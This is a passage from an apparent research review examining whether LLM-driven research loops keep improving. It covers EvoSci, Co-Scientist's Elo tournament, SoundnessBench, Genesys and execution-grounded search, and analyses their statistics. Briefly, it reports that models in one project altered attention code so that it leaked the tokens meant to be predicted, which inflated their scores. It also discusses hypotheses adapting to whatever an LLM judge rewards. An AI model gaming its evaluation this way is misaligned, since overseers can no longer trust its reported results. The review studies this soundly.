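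The later batch was chosen for its scores, which weakens this conclusion. The paper describes it in one place as the earliest batch with a noticeable improvement and in another as the one with the strongest improvement. Five independent runs of EvoSci on the same topic had NeurIPS scores with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If batches vary as much as runs do and quality does not change, the highest of four later batches will still beat the first by an average of 1.03 standard deviations, or 0.18. The average gain in the table is 0.19 on the NeurIPS form, and over all ten topics it is 0.02 on the ICLR form.

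Much of that variation probably comes from the reviewers. When Xiong and colleagues had the same ten NanoGPT ideas scored five times, the batch mean ranged from 3.3 to 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Publishing all five batches for every topic would have shown whether scores followed a trend and where it levelled off.

The tenth topic was grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Its ICLR score was 4.2 in both of the batches compared. The later batch was ideas 11 to 20, most of which still concerned memory-augmented networks and AI ethics. Ideas about grokking became common only after that, and dominated the last four rounds. The loop therefore moved towards its topic, but the comparison provides no evidence that the reviewers rated the more relevant ideas higher.

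A separate test compared EvoSci with a version without the evolutionary step, with the same computational budget. Evolution raised the average NeurIPS score from 3.38 to 3.42 and the ICLR score from 4.33 to 4.36. With five runs per topic, the standard error of each difference is about 0.03, so neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. On the ICLR form, five topics improved, five got worse, and NanoGPT alone accounts for nearly all of the average gain, although Xiong and colleagues call the gains systematic rather than the result of isolated cases.

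### Twelve versions of the same idea

EvoGens and EvoSci combine retrieval, selection and prompting, which makes it hard to attribute a change to any one of them. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, studied prompting alone. They gave a model a keyword, such as "ocean currents", and asked for a scientific idea of 100 to 200 words. They then repeatedly returned the latest version to the model with a one-line instruction to change it, until there were twelve versions. The model did no literature search, received no scores, and could not see the original task or any earlier version.

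The experiment used 50 keywords, four models and five instructions. Three instructions were vague, telling the model to improve the idea, make it better or refine it. Of the other two, one called for a more novel and surprising idea and the other for a more practical and feasible one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every version for originality, feasibility and clarity.

To detect repetition, Javaji and colleagues measured the share of two- and three-word phrases in each version that had not appeared in any earlier version. The table gives this share for the third and twelfth versions under four of the instructions.

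| Model | "Improve" | "Refine" | More novel | More practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.65 | 0.93 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.93 → 0.50 | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.95 → 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.77 → 0.49 | 0.69 → 0.37 | 0.82 → 0.62 | 0.81 → 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 → 0.05 | 0.38 → 0.04 | 0.47 → 0.08 | 0.38 → 0.06 |

The choice of model mattered most. Llama, a small model, was almost entirely repeating itself by the twelfth version, whatever the instruction. When asked for novelty, it ended with a text more than sixteen times as long as its first. Every model also repeated itself more when told to refine an idea than when told to improve it, although the two instructions mean nearly the same thing.

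One of the published examples illustrates that new phrases do not make a better idea. Claude's first idea for studying ocean currents was a swarm of small sensors that would follow the currents and map them in three dimensions. Gemini gave it 6 for originality and 5 for feasibility. Asked for something more novel, Claude proposed engineered microbes with built-in sensors, which scored 8 and 2, and then quantum-entangled organisms that sense the past and future, which scored 9 and 1. Both scores stayed there for the remaining nine versions, the last of which described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography.

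The originality curve in this example levels off after three versions, although the text kept changing and was no longer scientific. In the other tasks, too, asking for novelty raised originality early on while feasibility declined. Asking for practicality was more useful, and Claude's ideas scored close to full marks for feasibility and clarity by the eighth version. Javaji and colleagues conclude that ideas improve most in the first few versions, after which vague instructions often leave them no better or make them worse.

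Their experiments on difficult mathematics problems are a useful comparison because each problem has a known answer. By the twelfth version, Llama had solved 82% of the problems when told to elaborate on each step, but only about 34% when told to improve its solution. A plateau under a vague instruction is therefore not necessarily the model's limit. Without selection, a run can also lose a correct answer. Under "improve", Claude reached the right answer to one problem in its third version, kept it until the sixth, and then switched to a wrong answer for the rest of the run.

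### The effects of literature and instructions

Researchers have studied planned retrieval as a remedy for repetition since at least *Nova* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which has the model decide which fields to search before it retrieves any papers. Without retrieval or planning, the average number of ideas that were both unique and novel rose from 25 to 31 in the second round and hardly changed in the third. With retrieval but no planning, it was 42 in the second round and 44 in the third. The full system reached 3.4 times its starting number, but Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they saw no further increase after three rounds.

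Together with the EvoGens ablation, this suggests that fresh literature delays repetition mainly when the model searches beyond the area immediately around its current ideas. Specific instructions determine which quality changes, and pushing for one quality can harm another. Neither result shows that the research gets better. In EvoGens, directed search raised novelty more than sixfold but had almost no effect on the judge's preferences. Other experiments directly address how model-written variants come to resemble one another even without selection.

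The automatic measures also make it difficult to compare systems across papers. Nova treats two texts as similar when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.3, while EvoGens uses 0.4 for novelty. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses 0.5. Results can differ even when the threshold is the same. Chen and Zhang report a diversity of 0.898 for their own system, MAGenIdeas, whereas Li and colleagues measured 0.17 for it, both with a threshold of 0.8. Pool size could explain part of the gap, since each idea in a larger pool has more potential near-copies. Differences in the underlying model or the wording of the summaries could also contribute.

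Embedding distance cannot distinguish an original proposal from an irrelevant or impossible one. The idea of the ocean as an autobiography would probably count as novel against any set of oceanography papers. Human ratings could expose such cases, but Li and colleagues collected none, and EvoSci and the prompting study relied on LLM judges. Hu and colleagues had ten experts compare Nova's final ideas with those of three other systems. The experts did not compare ideas from successive rounds, so their ratings cannot show whether later ideas were better.

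## Google's Co-Scientist: ratings that keep rising, and what they measure

Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, is the main counterexample to the idea that research agents plateau early. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, first published February 2025) reports that the ratings of the system's hypotheses kept rising for as long as it ran. The latest version of the paper adds tests of the system's separate parts. The ratings come from a tournament in which a language model picks the winners, so they reflect scientific quality only as far as the model's choices do.

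### How the hypotheses compete

Co-Scientist, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.0, takes a research goal that a scientist has described in ordinary language and divides the work among several agents. Each agent is Gemini with its own prompts. The Generation agent searches the web, reads papers and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. The Reflection agent reviews the hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty. It first discards the weakest in a quick review without web search, then gives the rest a full review with search.

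The Ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs. If both are highly ranked, the match is a simulated debate over several turns, ending with a decision about which is better. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single, shorter comparison. The agent tends to match similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones.

The Evolution agent produces variants of existing hypotheses. It can fill gaps in a hypothesis using retrieved papers, make it more practical, simplify it, combine it with other leading hypotheses, or write one that deliberately differs from them. Selection is elitist because each variant enters the tournament as a new hypothesis while the original stays in.

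The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates, and the program adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. The model's weights stay fixed, but the prompts change based on what won and lost earlier matches.

### From matches to Elo ratings

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. If *A* and *B* have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of matches that *A* wins is

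$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after a match the standard update is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating. With a lead of 200 points, $E_A = 1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%. If *K* is 32, the favourite gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing, so its rating holds steady if it wins 76% of the time.

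Elo ratings have no upper limit. Suppose each new batch of hypotheses beats the previous batch in 76% of matches. Every batch then rates 200 points above the last, and the sixth batch leads the first by 1,000 points. At that gap, the sixth batch should beat the first 99.7% of the time. This win rate can barely rise any further, but the seventh batch can still gain another 200 points. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* by treating Elo as the logarithm of a competitor's strength. A competitor with strength $\gamma_A$ beats one with strength $\gamma_B$ with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$. Strength can grow indefinitely even though this probability cannot exceed 1.

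Every match also has a winner, so Elo ratings could rise across a series of plans even if the mean score on the ACL form stayed flat, as it did in DLMA's last generation.

Ratings on an open-ended scale can still level off. Fogelson and colleagues cite board-game experiments in which Elo ratings eventually stopped rising as programs used more computing power during play. The open-ended scale alone therefore does not explain the rise in Co-Scientist's ratings.

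### The ratings over a run

Gottweis and colleagues analysed 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, that users had entered by 3 February 2025. For each goal, they divided the hypotheses into ten equal groups in the order the system had generated them. They recorded the best rating in each group and the mean of its ten highest ratings, then averaged both over all the goals. Both averages rise over the run, though the paper only plots them and doesn't tabulate the values.

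Blind sampling would not produce this rise, because the tenth slice should be no better than the first if both contain the same number of hypotheses. If the ratings are comparable across slices, later hypotheses must differ from earlier ones in some way that helps them win matches.

The trend was the same for 15 harder goals set by seven biomedical experts. The experts also wrote their best guesses, which competed in the tournament along with answers from five other models. Co-Scientist ended with higher ratings than all of them, although two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computing.

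In another test, the system started from the experts' guesses and refined them. The refined guesses' ratings at first rose about as fast as those of the system's own hypotheses, then overtook them. Gottweis and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and it is also based on the tournament's ratings.

"Towards an AI co-scientist" reports "no evidence of performance saturation as measured by Elo" and suggests that more computing could bring further improvement. Its curves divide each run into tenths, so it is hard to tell how much more computing another 100 points would require. An average over 203 goals can also keep rising after the ratings for many individual goals have levelled off.

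### How ratings can rise while quality stands still

A hypothesis's rating depends on the rest of the pool. Under the standard update, one hypothesis in each match gains the points the other loses, so the pool's average stays at 1200. Suppose one hypothesis is 200 points stronger than the ordinary ones, and all of them have played enough matches for their ratings to settle.

| Hypotheses in the pool | Rating of the strong one | Rating of each ordinary one |
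|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1300 | 1100 |
| 10 | 1380 | 1180 |
| 100 | 1398 | 1198 |

The strong hypothesis gains 98 points although neither it nor the quality of its competitors has changed. This effect would make the curves steeper if Gottweis and colleagues recorded each slice's ratings as the run progressed, but it would not distort the comparison between slices if they took all the ratings from the final tournament. Their description fits either procedure.

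A more serious problem is that the loop can adapt hypotheses to whatever the judge rewards. The Meta-review agent passes criticisms from the reviews and debates to the agents that write hypotheses, so later hypotheses can avoid them. This may well improve the science. In the paper's example, most reviews of a proposed drug mention that it may not reach the brain, and the summary ensures that all later reviews check for this. But if the judge also rewards detail or confident wording, the loop can produce more of both, and the ratings will rise just as they would if the science had improved.

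The February version warns that the metric may favour attributes that do not match quality, accuracy or scientists' preferences. In chess, the rules determine who won, so a higher rating reflects more success at the game. In Co-Scientist's tournament, a hypothesis wins when a model picks it as the better one, so only a check from outside the tournament can establish whether it is better.

### Checks against known answers

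The main check of whether Co-Scientist's Elo ratings track correctness uses GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from the hardest subset as research goals. They grouped its responses into bands of 50 Elo points and found that higher-rated responses were more often correct. Because some questions are easier than others, they also measured how often Gemini 2.0 alone answered the questions in each band correctly. The latest version of the paper also compares responses to the same question, and higher-ranked responses were again more accurate on average.

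This is good evidence that the tournament ratings reflect more than style. Choosing the top-rated response to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. However, the analysis groups responses by rating, not by when the system produced them, so it does not test whether accuracy improved over a run. It is also unclear how well the result applies to open research questions, where there is no known answer for the judge to work out.

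An ablation in the latest version comes closest to testing improvement across rounds. It compares the best hypothesis the system wrote directly with the best one the Evolution agent had refined. On GPQA, accuracy was 70.9% for the direct hypotheses and 75.4% for the refined ones, a gain of 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11). The paper calls refinement "a critical driver of hypothesis quality", but the interval is also consistent with no effect or a small loss.

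The comparison also covers only the 134 of 150 questions on which a refined hypothesis ranked first, and the gain is six more correct answers among those 134. On the other 16 questions, a hypothesis that the Evolution agent had not refined ranked first in the tournament. If those hypotheses were correct often enough, the gain would disappear.

A second test used 200 biology papers published after the model's training data ended. Co-Scientist had to rediscover a hypothesis from each paper, while a filter kept the answer out of its search results. Refinement raised the average best score from 4.7 to 5.6 on an automatically graded ten-point scale, with a confidence interval for the gain of 0.05 to 1.7. This is evidence that refinement helps, provided the best refined hypothesis was not chosen from a larger group than the best unrefined one. The test compared hypotheses only before and after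 refinement, so it provides little evidence about whether the gains continue from the first tenth of a run to the last.

Other ablations tested the judging. In 1,800 matches between highly rated responses, the debate format picked the correct response more often than a simple comparison did, and it nearly eliminated the judge's tendency to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Web search helped the Reflection agent recognise ideas that were not new. For hypotheses taken from published papers, the agent gave an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

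The reviews were much less reliable at predicting correctness. The paper measures this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a correct idea gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. On the rediscovery task, it was 0.521 for ordinary full reviews and 0.597 for reviews guided by the Meta-review agent. On GPQA, it was 0.629 and 0.634. The Meta-review agent appears to help, but even the reviews it guided were not far above chance on the rediscovery task, which resembles research more closely than GPQA does.

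### Experts and laboratory tests

The experts who had set the research goals compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other models on 11 of the 15 goals, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best, and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5). Random rankings would average 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so the experts' preference for Co-Scientist is hard to distinguish from chance. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

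Four LLM judges were more favourable. In the February version, three of the four preferred Co-Scientist on average across the same 11 goals. In the latest version, all four preferred it on average across all 15 goals. Nine oncologists also gave mostly high ratings to 78 of its proposals for using existing drugs against cancer, after a colleague removed implausible ones. These evaluations all concern finished outputs, and none compares hypotheses from early in a run with later ones.

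The laboratory tests are the strongest evidence that Co-Scientist can produce useful hypotheses. In one test, specialists chose five existing drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist also proposed drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts selected three of these for testing, and one, KIRA6, had an effect. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against non-leukaemic control cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the controls.

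Experts also selected three proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced fibrosis in laboratory-grown liver tissue. In another test, the system's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched an unpublished discovery by human researchers.

These experiments do not test the rating curve either. Researchers tested highly ranked hypotheses, usually ones that experts had selected, and did not compare them with low-rated or early ones. Testing a random sample from the first and last slices would show whether the later hypotheses are better, but it would need far more laboratory work than any of the published tests.

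### What happens when people carry out the ideas

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) of Stanford University examined how well judgments of research ideas hold up once someone has done the research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and expert reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

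According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI agent had already written 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in its own tournament, in which a language model compared ideas in pairs. The table compares the experts' scores before and after execution, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
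| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although these differences were not statistically significant when each idea's scores were averaged into one. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to score lower for excitement afterwards.

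The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average against 113, so poor execution could be an alternative explanation. But reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. For six AI ideas, the researchers used automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters, which made the project weaker. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

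Si and colleagues attribute much of the gap to reviewers having only the idea to judge at first. Those reviewers often assumed that the method would work, and they rarely noticed missing baselines or high computing costs, which became clear in the written results. The study covers only prompting research and a model from 2024, so newer models' ideas may hold up better.

The reviewers in this study were people, which suggests that replacing an LLM judge with human experts would not fully solve the problem. Judging ideas on paper still has some value, since the reviewers' average scores for the human ideas held up well except on the overall measure. Such judging worked worst on the model-written ideas, the kind an evolving pool contains. Si and colleagues suggest selecting and revising ideas by their experimental results, as some later systems do.

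### Telling sound proposals from unsound ones

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated twelve models and found the optimism bias that Chen and colleagues cite in their survey, even on the narrower question of whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis at all. The benchmark has 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones, all without results. It leaves out papers with intermediate soundness scores or substantial disagreement among the ICLR reviewers.

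Each model judged the proposals under a standard prompt and a strict one, which told it to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the percentage of unsound proposals each model rejected and the percentage of sound ones it accepted.

| Model | Standard: unsound rejected | Standard: sound accepted | Strict: unsound rejected | Strict: sound accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
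| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 99.4 | 39.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all twelve | 26.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 36.2 |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt reduced this to 20%, but the models also rejected most of the sound proposals. Unlike the models, ICLR's reviewers had seen the results, which could make the comparison unfair. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound.

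A model that approves too many proposals can still judge a tournament well, because a tournament only needs candidates to be ranked correctly. The same percentages give a rough estimate of ranking ability. If a model judges a sound proposal and an unsound one separately, prefers the one it approves, and chooses at random when the verdicts match, its chance of choosing correctly is the average of the two percentages. Across all twelve models, this is 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt and Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict one do best, at close to 70%. More finely graded scores or a debate might improve the ranking, but rival versions of the same plan would probably be harder to rank than these clearly separated groups.

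Soundness may even be one of the easier qualities for LLM judges to assess. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which LLM-written paper reviews focused too much on technical validity, and less on novelty than expert reviews did.

The result most favourable to LLM judges comes from a test with planted errors. Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but the model remained insensitive to subtler flaws. A judge like this would be useful in the first rounds of evolution, when it could remove badly designed plans. Once only subtle differences remained, it would be much less able to tell which plan was better, but a tournament would still produce a winner in every match and its ratings could keep rising.

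## Genesys: evolving model designs with and without experimental results

Genesys evolves designs for small language models and selects among them using results from training them, rather than a judge's opinion. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) also reports a version that could not use these results. Comparing the two versions tests whether a selection signal that tracks quality poorly can cause plateaus.

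### How Genesys represents and changes a design

A language model usually passes text through a stack of similar blocks, and Genesys designs the block. It stores each block as a tree of code units. In a GPT-style block, one unit handles attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and another processes each position separately. Every unit takes in and returns data of the same shape, so Genesys can replace one unit without rewriting the rest.

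The tree of designs starts with five created by humans: GPT, Mamba2, RWKV6, RetNet and TTT. To make a new design, a proposer agent receives the parent designs, research papers and other earlier designs. In 75% of cases it changes part of one parent, in 20% it combines two parents, and in 5% it starts from scratch. It writes a research proposal, which goes ahead only if a reviewer agent rates it highly enough. The agents ran on a mix of 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

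Other agents then write the code one unit at a time. Automatic checks confirm that the model runs, that it cannot see later words when predicting the next one, and that its error falls during a brief training test. If a unit fails, the agents rewrite only that unit. If each attempt at a unit succeeds half the time, a five-unit design takes an average of ten attempts when written unit by unit, but $2^5 = 32$ when all five units must succeed in the same attempt.

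Genesys produced valid code for 92% of 100 proposals. This fell to 73% when the agents wrote whole designs at once, and to 30% without the automatic checks. Failure to implement ideas therefore limits Genesys much less than it would a simpler agent.

### How it selects designs

The system selects by fitness, which the paper defines as average benchmark performance. If $\mathrm{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$ is the performance of design *B* on benchmark $D_i$ when trained at model size $S_j$, then over *M* benchmarks and *K* sizes

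$$F(B) = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathrm{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$$

Training every design at every size would take too much compute, so Genesys allows fewer training runs as the models get larger: 1,000 at 14 million parameters, 400 at 31 million, 150 at 70 million, 40 at 125 million and five at 350 million. Designs that do well at one size are more likely to be trained at the next.

Genesys never discards a design. It usually picks parents from designs in the top quarter for both fitness and the number of model sizes they were tested at. About 15% of the time it picks from well-tested designs with lower fitness instead, and it occasionally returns to one of the five human designs.

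### Measuring progress over a run

Cheng and colleagues track the mean fitness of a population of 50 designs, which they recalculate after each generation of 25 new designs. The population seems to be the 50 most recent designs, because the mean rose by just 0.01% over 300 designs in a version of Genesys that could build only on the five human designs. If the population were the best 50 designs so far, its mean would rise even under blind sampling. A rise in this measure therefore means that new designs are getting better.

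The end gain is the change in mean fitness from the first population to the last, as a percentage of the starting value, and the peak gain is the change from the first population to the highest. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall along the way. The Sharpe ratio, borrowed from finance, measures how steady the progress was. If $d_g$ is the change in mean fitness at generation *g*, then

$$SR = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(d_g)}{\mathrm{sd}(d_g)}$$

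Suppose two runs both start at a mean fitness of 58 and end at 60.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 58, 59, 59, 60, 60 | 58, 61, 59, 62, 60 |
| Changes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3, −2, 3, −2 |
| Mean change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Peak gain, in points | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum drawdown, in points | 0 | −2 |

Run A's Sharpe ratio is five times Run B's, although both runs ended at the same fitness and Run B reached a higher peak. Steadiness matters less in a search that keeps all its earlier designs than it does to an investor, who may have to sell after a fall. The ratio also ignores the order of the changes, so it cannot distinguish a run that improved early and then stopped from one that improved late.

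### When the gains came

The table shows the results for the full system and the reduced versions. Gains and drawdowns are percentages.

| Version | Designs | End gain | Peak gain | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 300 | 4.10 | 4.16 | 0.690 | −0.38 |
| No experimental results | 300 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 0.263 | −1.10 |
| No literature | 300 | 3.37 | 3.67 | 0.567 | −0.62 |
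| Human parents only | 300 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.002 | −0.76 |
| Human parents, new designs as references | 300 | 2.81 | 4.61 | 0.196 | −2.46 |
| Full system | 500 | 5.87 | 6.72 | 0.484 | −0.79 |
| No experimental results | 500 | 1.69 | 3.20 | 0.122 | −1.13 |
| Full system | 1,000 | 7.13 | 8.13 | 0.265 | −1.55 |

In the full system, mean fitness rose from about 58.5 on a 100-point scale to a peak of 63.3. The average gain per generation fell from 0.41 percentage points over the first 300 designs to 0.22 over the next 200 and 0.06 over the last 500. More than four fifths of the final gain came in the first half of the run, and the mean ended a point below its peak. Cheng and colleagues say the run showed "signs of convergence".

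Whether this counts as a plateau depends on the noise, which we can estimate from the table. Dividing the mean change by the Sharpe ratio gives the standard deviation of the changes, about 0.7 percentage points over the full run. If that variation comes only from which designs happen to be in each population, the difference between two populations with no designs in common has a standard error of about 1 point. The last 500 designs added 1.3 points to the end gain, which is compatible with either slow progress or none.

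The slowdown also explains most of the fall in the Sharpe ratio, from 0.69 to 0.27. The average change was much smaller over 1,000 designs than over the first 300, while the changes varied only slightly more. Sharpe ratios are therefore comparable only between runs of the same length.

### Removing the experimental results

In the version without experimental results, Genesys chose parents at random instead of by fitness, though the researchers still measured the fitness of its designs to plot the curve. After 500 designs, the full system had 2.1 times this version's peak gain, 3.5 times its end gain and 4.0 times its Sharpe ratio. Without results, the end gain also fell from 2.20% after 300 designs to 1.69% after 500.

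By the same noise estimate, the difference in end gain between two versions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 4.2-point gap after 500 designs is nearly three times that, so it is probably not due to chance. The 1.9-point gap after 300 designs would not have been convincing on its own.

This is good evidence that experimental results help, but it doesn't show how. The proposer normally sees reports on how the parent designs performed, so the results can improve both its proposals and the choice of parents. They may also steer the search away from designs that fail during training or evaluation, which made up 27% of designs without the results and 9% in the full system. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing parents that work, which would not require an accurate measure of how good they are.

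The comparison also doesn't directly test an LLM judge against experiments, because the version without results selected parents at random. Both versions presumably kept the reviewer agent, which filtered proposals before any code existed. The closest evidence is that the reviewer's ratings had a correlation close to zero with the fitness of the resulting designs. However, a correlation was harder to detect because low-rated proposals never reached training and some of the models barely varied their ratings. GPT-4o used only five different values. If the ratings do carry so little information about fitness, choosing parents by rating would work about as well as choosing them at random. The version without results would then be a rough guide to how a loop that relies on a judge, like DLMA's, would do at this task.

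### Literature and earlier designs

Removing access to the literature lowered the end gain from 4.10% to 3.37%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that literature matters for stable progress, but the 0.7-point difference is well within the estimated noise.

Access to earlier designs had a clearer effect. With only the five human designs as parents and no access to its own earlier work, Genesys made no progress. When it could also consult its earlier designs as references, it ended with a gain of 2.81% and peaked at 4.61%, above the full system's peak of 4.16% after the same number of designs. But the gains were much less steady, with a maximum drawdown of 2.46%. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal from reading earlier designs even when it cannot build on them directly.

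### How the best designs compare with human ones

The fitness gains are measured from the first population, so they do not show whether Genesys improved on the human designs it began with. To test this, the researchers trained its five best designs and five human designs, with RWKV7 in place of RWKV6, at 125 million and 350 million parameters. These are their average accuracies on nine benchmarks, in percent.

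| Model size | Best human design | Best new design | Mean of five human | Mean of five new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 58.37 (Mamba2) | 58.39 (HMamba) | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| 350 million | 61.78 (GPT) | 61.81 (Geogate) | 60.8 | 60.2 |

The paper reports that the new designs matched or outperformed the human ones on seven of the nine benchmarks at the smaller size and six at the larger. For each benchmark, these counts compare the best of the five new designs with the best of the five human ones, so no single design achieved either count. If the two groups were equally good and the benchmarks independent, the new designs would win at least six of nine about 25% of the time.

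The averages suggest that the best new designs are about as good as the human ones. Cheng and colleagues call them "highly competitive" with known architectures in the preprint, but only "competitive" in the version published at NeurIPS. This is a considerable achievement for an automated system, but after more than a thousand designs it had not clearly improved on the human designs it started from.

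### The limits of small models and single runs

Fitness is a weaker signal than one might expect from experimental results, because the models are small. Most training runs used models with 14 million parameters, which learn too little to do well on many of the benchmarks. On seven of the nine benchmarks, the average model trained during the run scored within about two points of the random baseline.

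MRPC, a test of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, shows how this can distort the scores. At 350 million parameters, the GPT and RWKV7 designs both scored exactly 68.38%, and the random baseline scored 31.62%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the models gave the same answer to every question and the baseline always gave the opposite one. A design could therefore gain about 37 points just by switching its answer. MRPC scores also varied more during the run than scores on any other benchmark, so selection may have partly favoured designs that leaned towards the more common answer.

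It is unclear how much this affected fitness. The designs' mean fitness was 0.61, but a plain average of the benchmark scores in the paper is only about a third, so the fitness values must involve some selection or rescaling that the formula omits.

Rankings also changed with model size. HMamba had the highest average at 125 million parameters but came fifth at 350 million, while GPT rose from fifth to second. The best-performing design at 14 million parameters may therefore not be the best starting point for a better large model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing resources to test models with billions of parameters.

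They also report only one set of results for each version, so the variation between runs is unknown. The noise estimates above treat designs as independent, but in the full system many designs descended from a few successful parents. Good or bad luck with an early design could therefore raise or lower the fitness of hundreds of later ones. Several runs of each version would show how much of the gap depends on such luck. Adding a version that chose parents by the reviewer's ratings would allow a direct comparison between a judge and an experiment, which this study lacks.

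## Execution-guided search: research ideas selected by running them

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models propose any change to a training program, from a new learning rate to a new architecture, whereas Genesys could change only one block of a language model. They scored each proposal by running it. The team includes the three researchers who wrote *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which had suggested selecting model-written ideas by their experimental results. The team tested two ways of using those results. Evolutionary search adds earlier results to the prompt without changing the model's weights, while reinforcement learning uses the results to update the weights of the model that writes the ideas.

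### How the executor scores an idea

The executor is a program that takes ideas in ordinary language and returns a benchmark score for each. A language model reads the idea and the existing code, then writes ten versions of the code change it calls for in parallel. If a version does not fit the existing code, the model can revise it up to twice. The program keeps the first version that fits, sends it to a GPU cluster and runs the experiment. If the code crashes, the idea gets no valid score.

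One task was to find a better way to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Each idea got the same training time and was scored by the highest accuracy the model reached on validation problems.

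The other task was to train a 124-million-parameter model on web text. It comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to reach a validation loss (prediction error on text kept out of training) of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Si and colleagues instead ran every idea for the same 25 minutes and used the reciprocal of the final loss as its score. They measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the best program.

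Several times during early development, models changed the attention mechanism in a way that leaked the tokens the trained model was supposed to predict. To prevent this, the researchers froze the evaluation settings and made the final validation predict one token at a time. On the mathematics task, they kept the validation code in a file that the executor could not open.

In a test with 50 ideas per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas to run on the mathematics task and 90% on the speedrun task. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the rates fell to 42% and 78%. Whether an idea gets a score therefore depends heavily on the model that implements it. In the evolutionary search, each model implemented its own ideas.

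### From new ideas to combinations

The search begins with a batch of independent ideas. In later epochs, as the paper calls its generations, the program divides each batch of *N* ideas between combining earlier successes and exploring:

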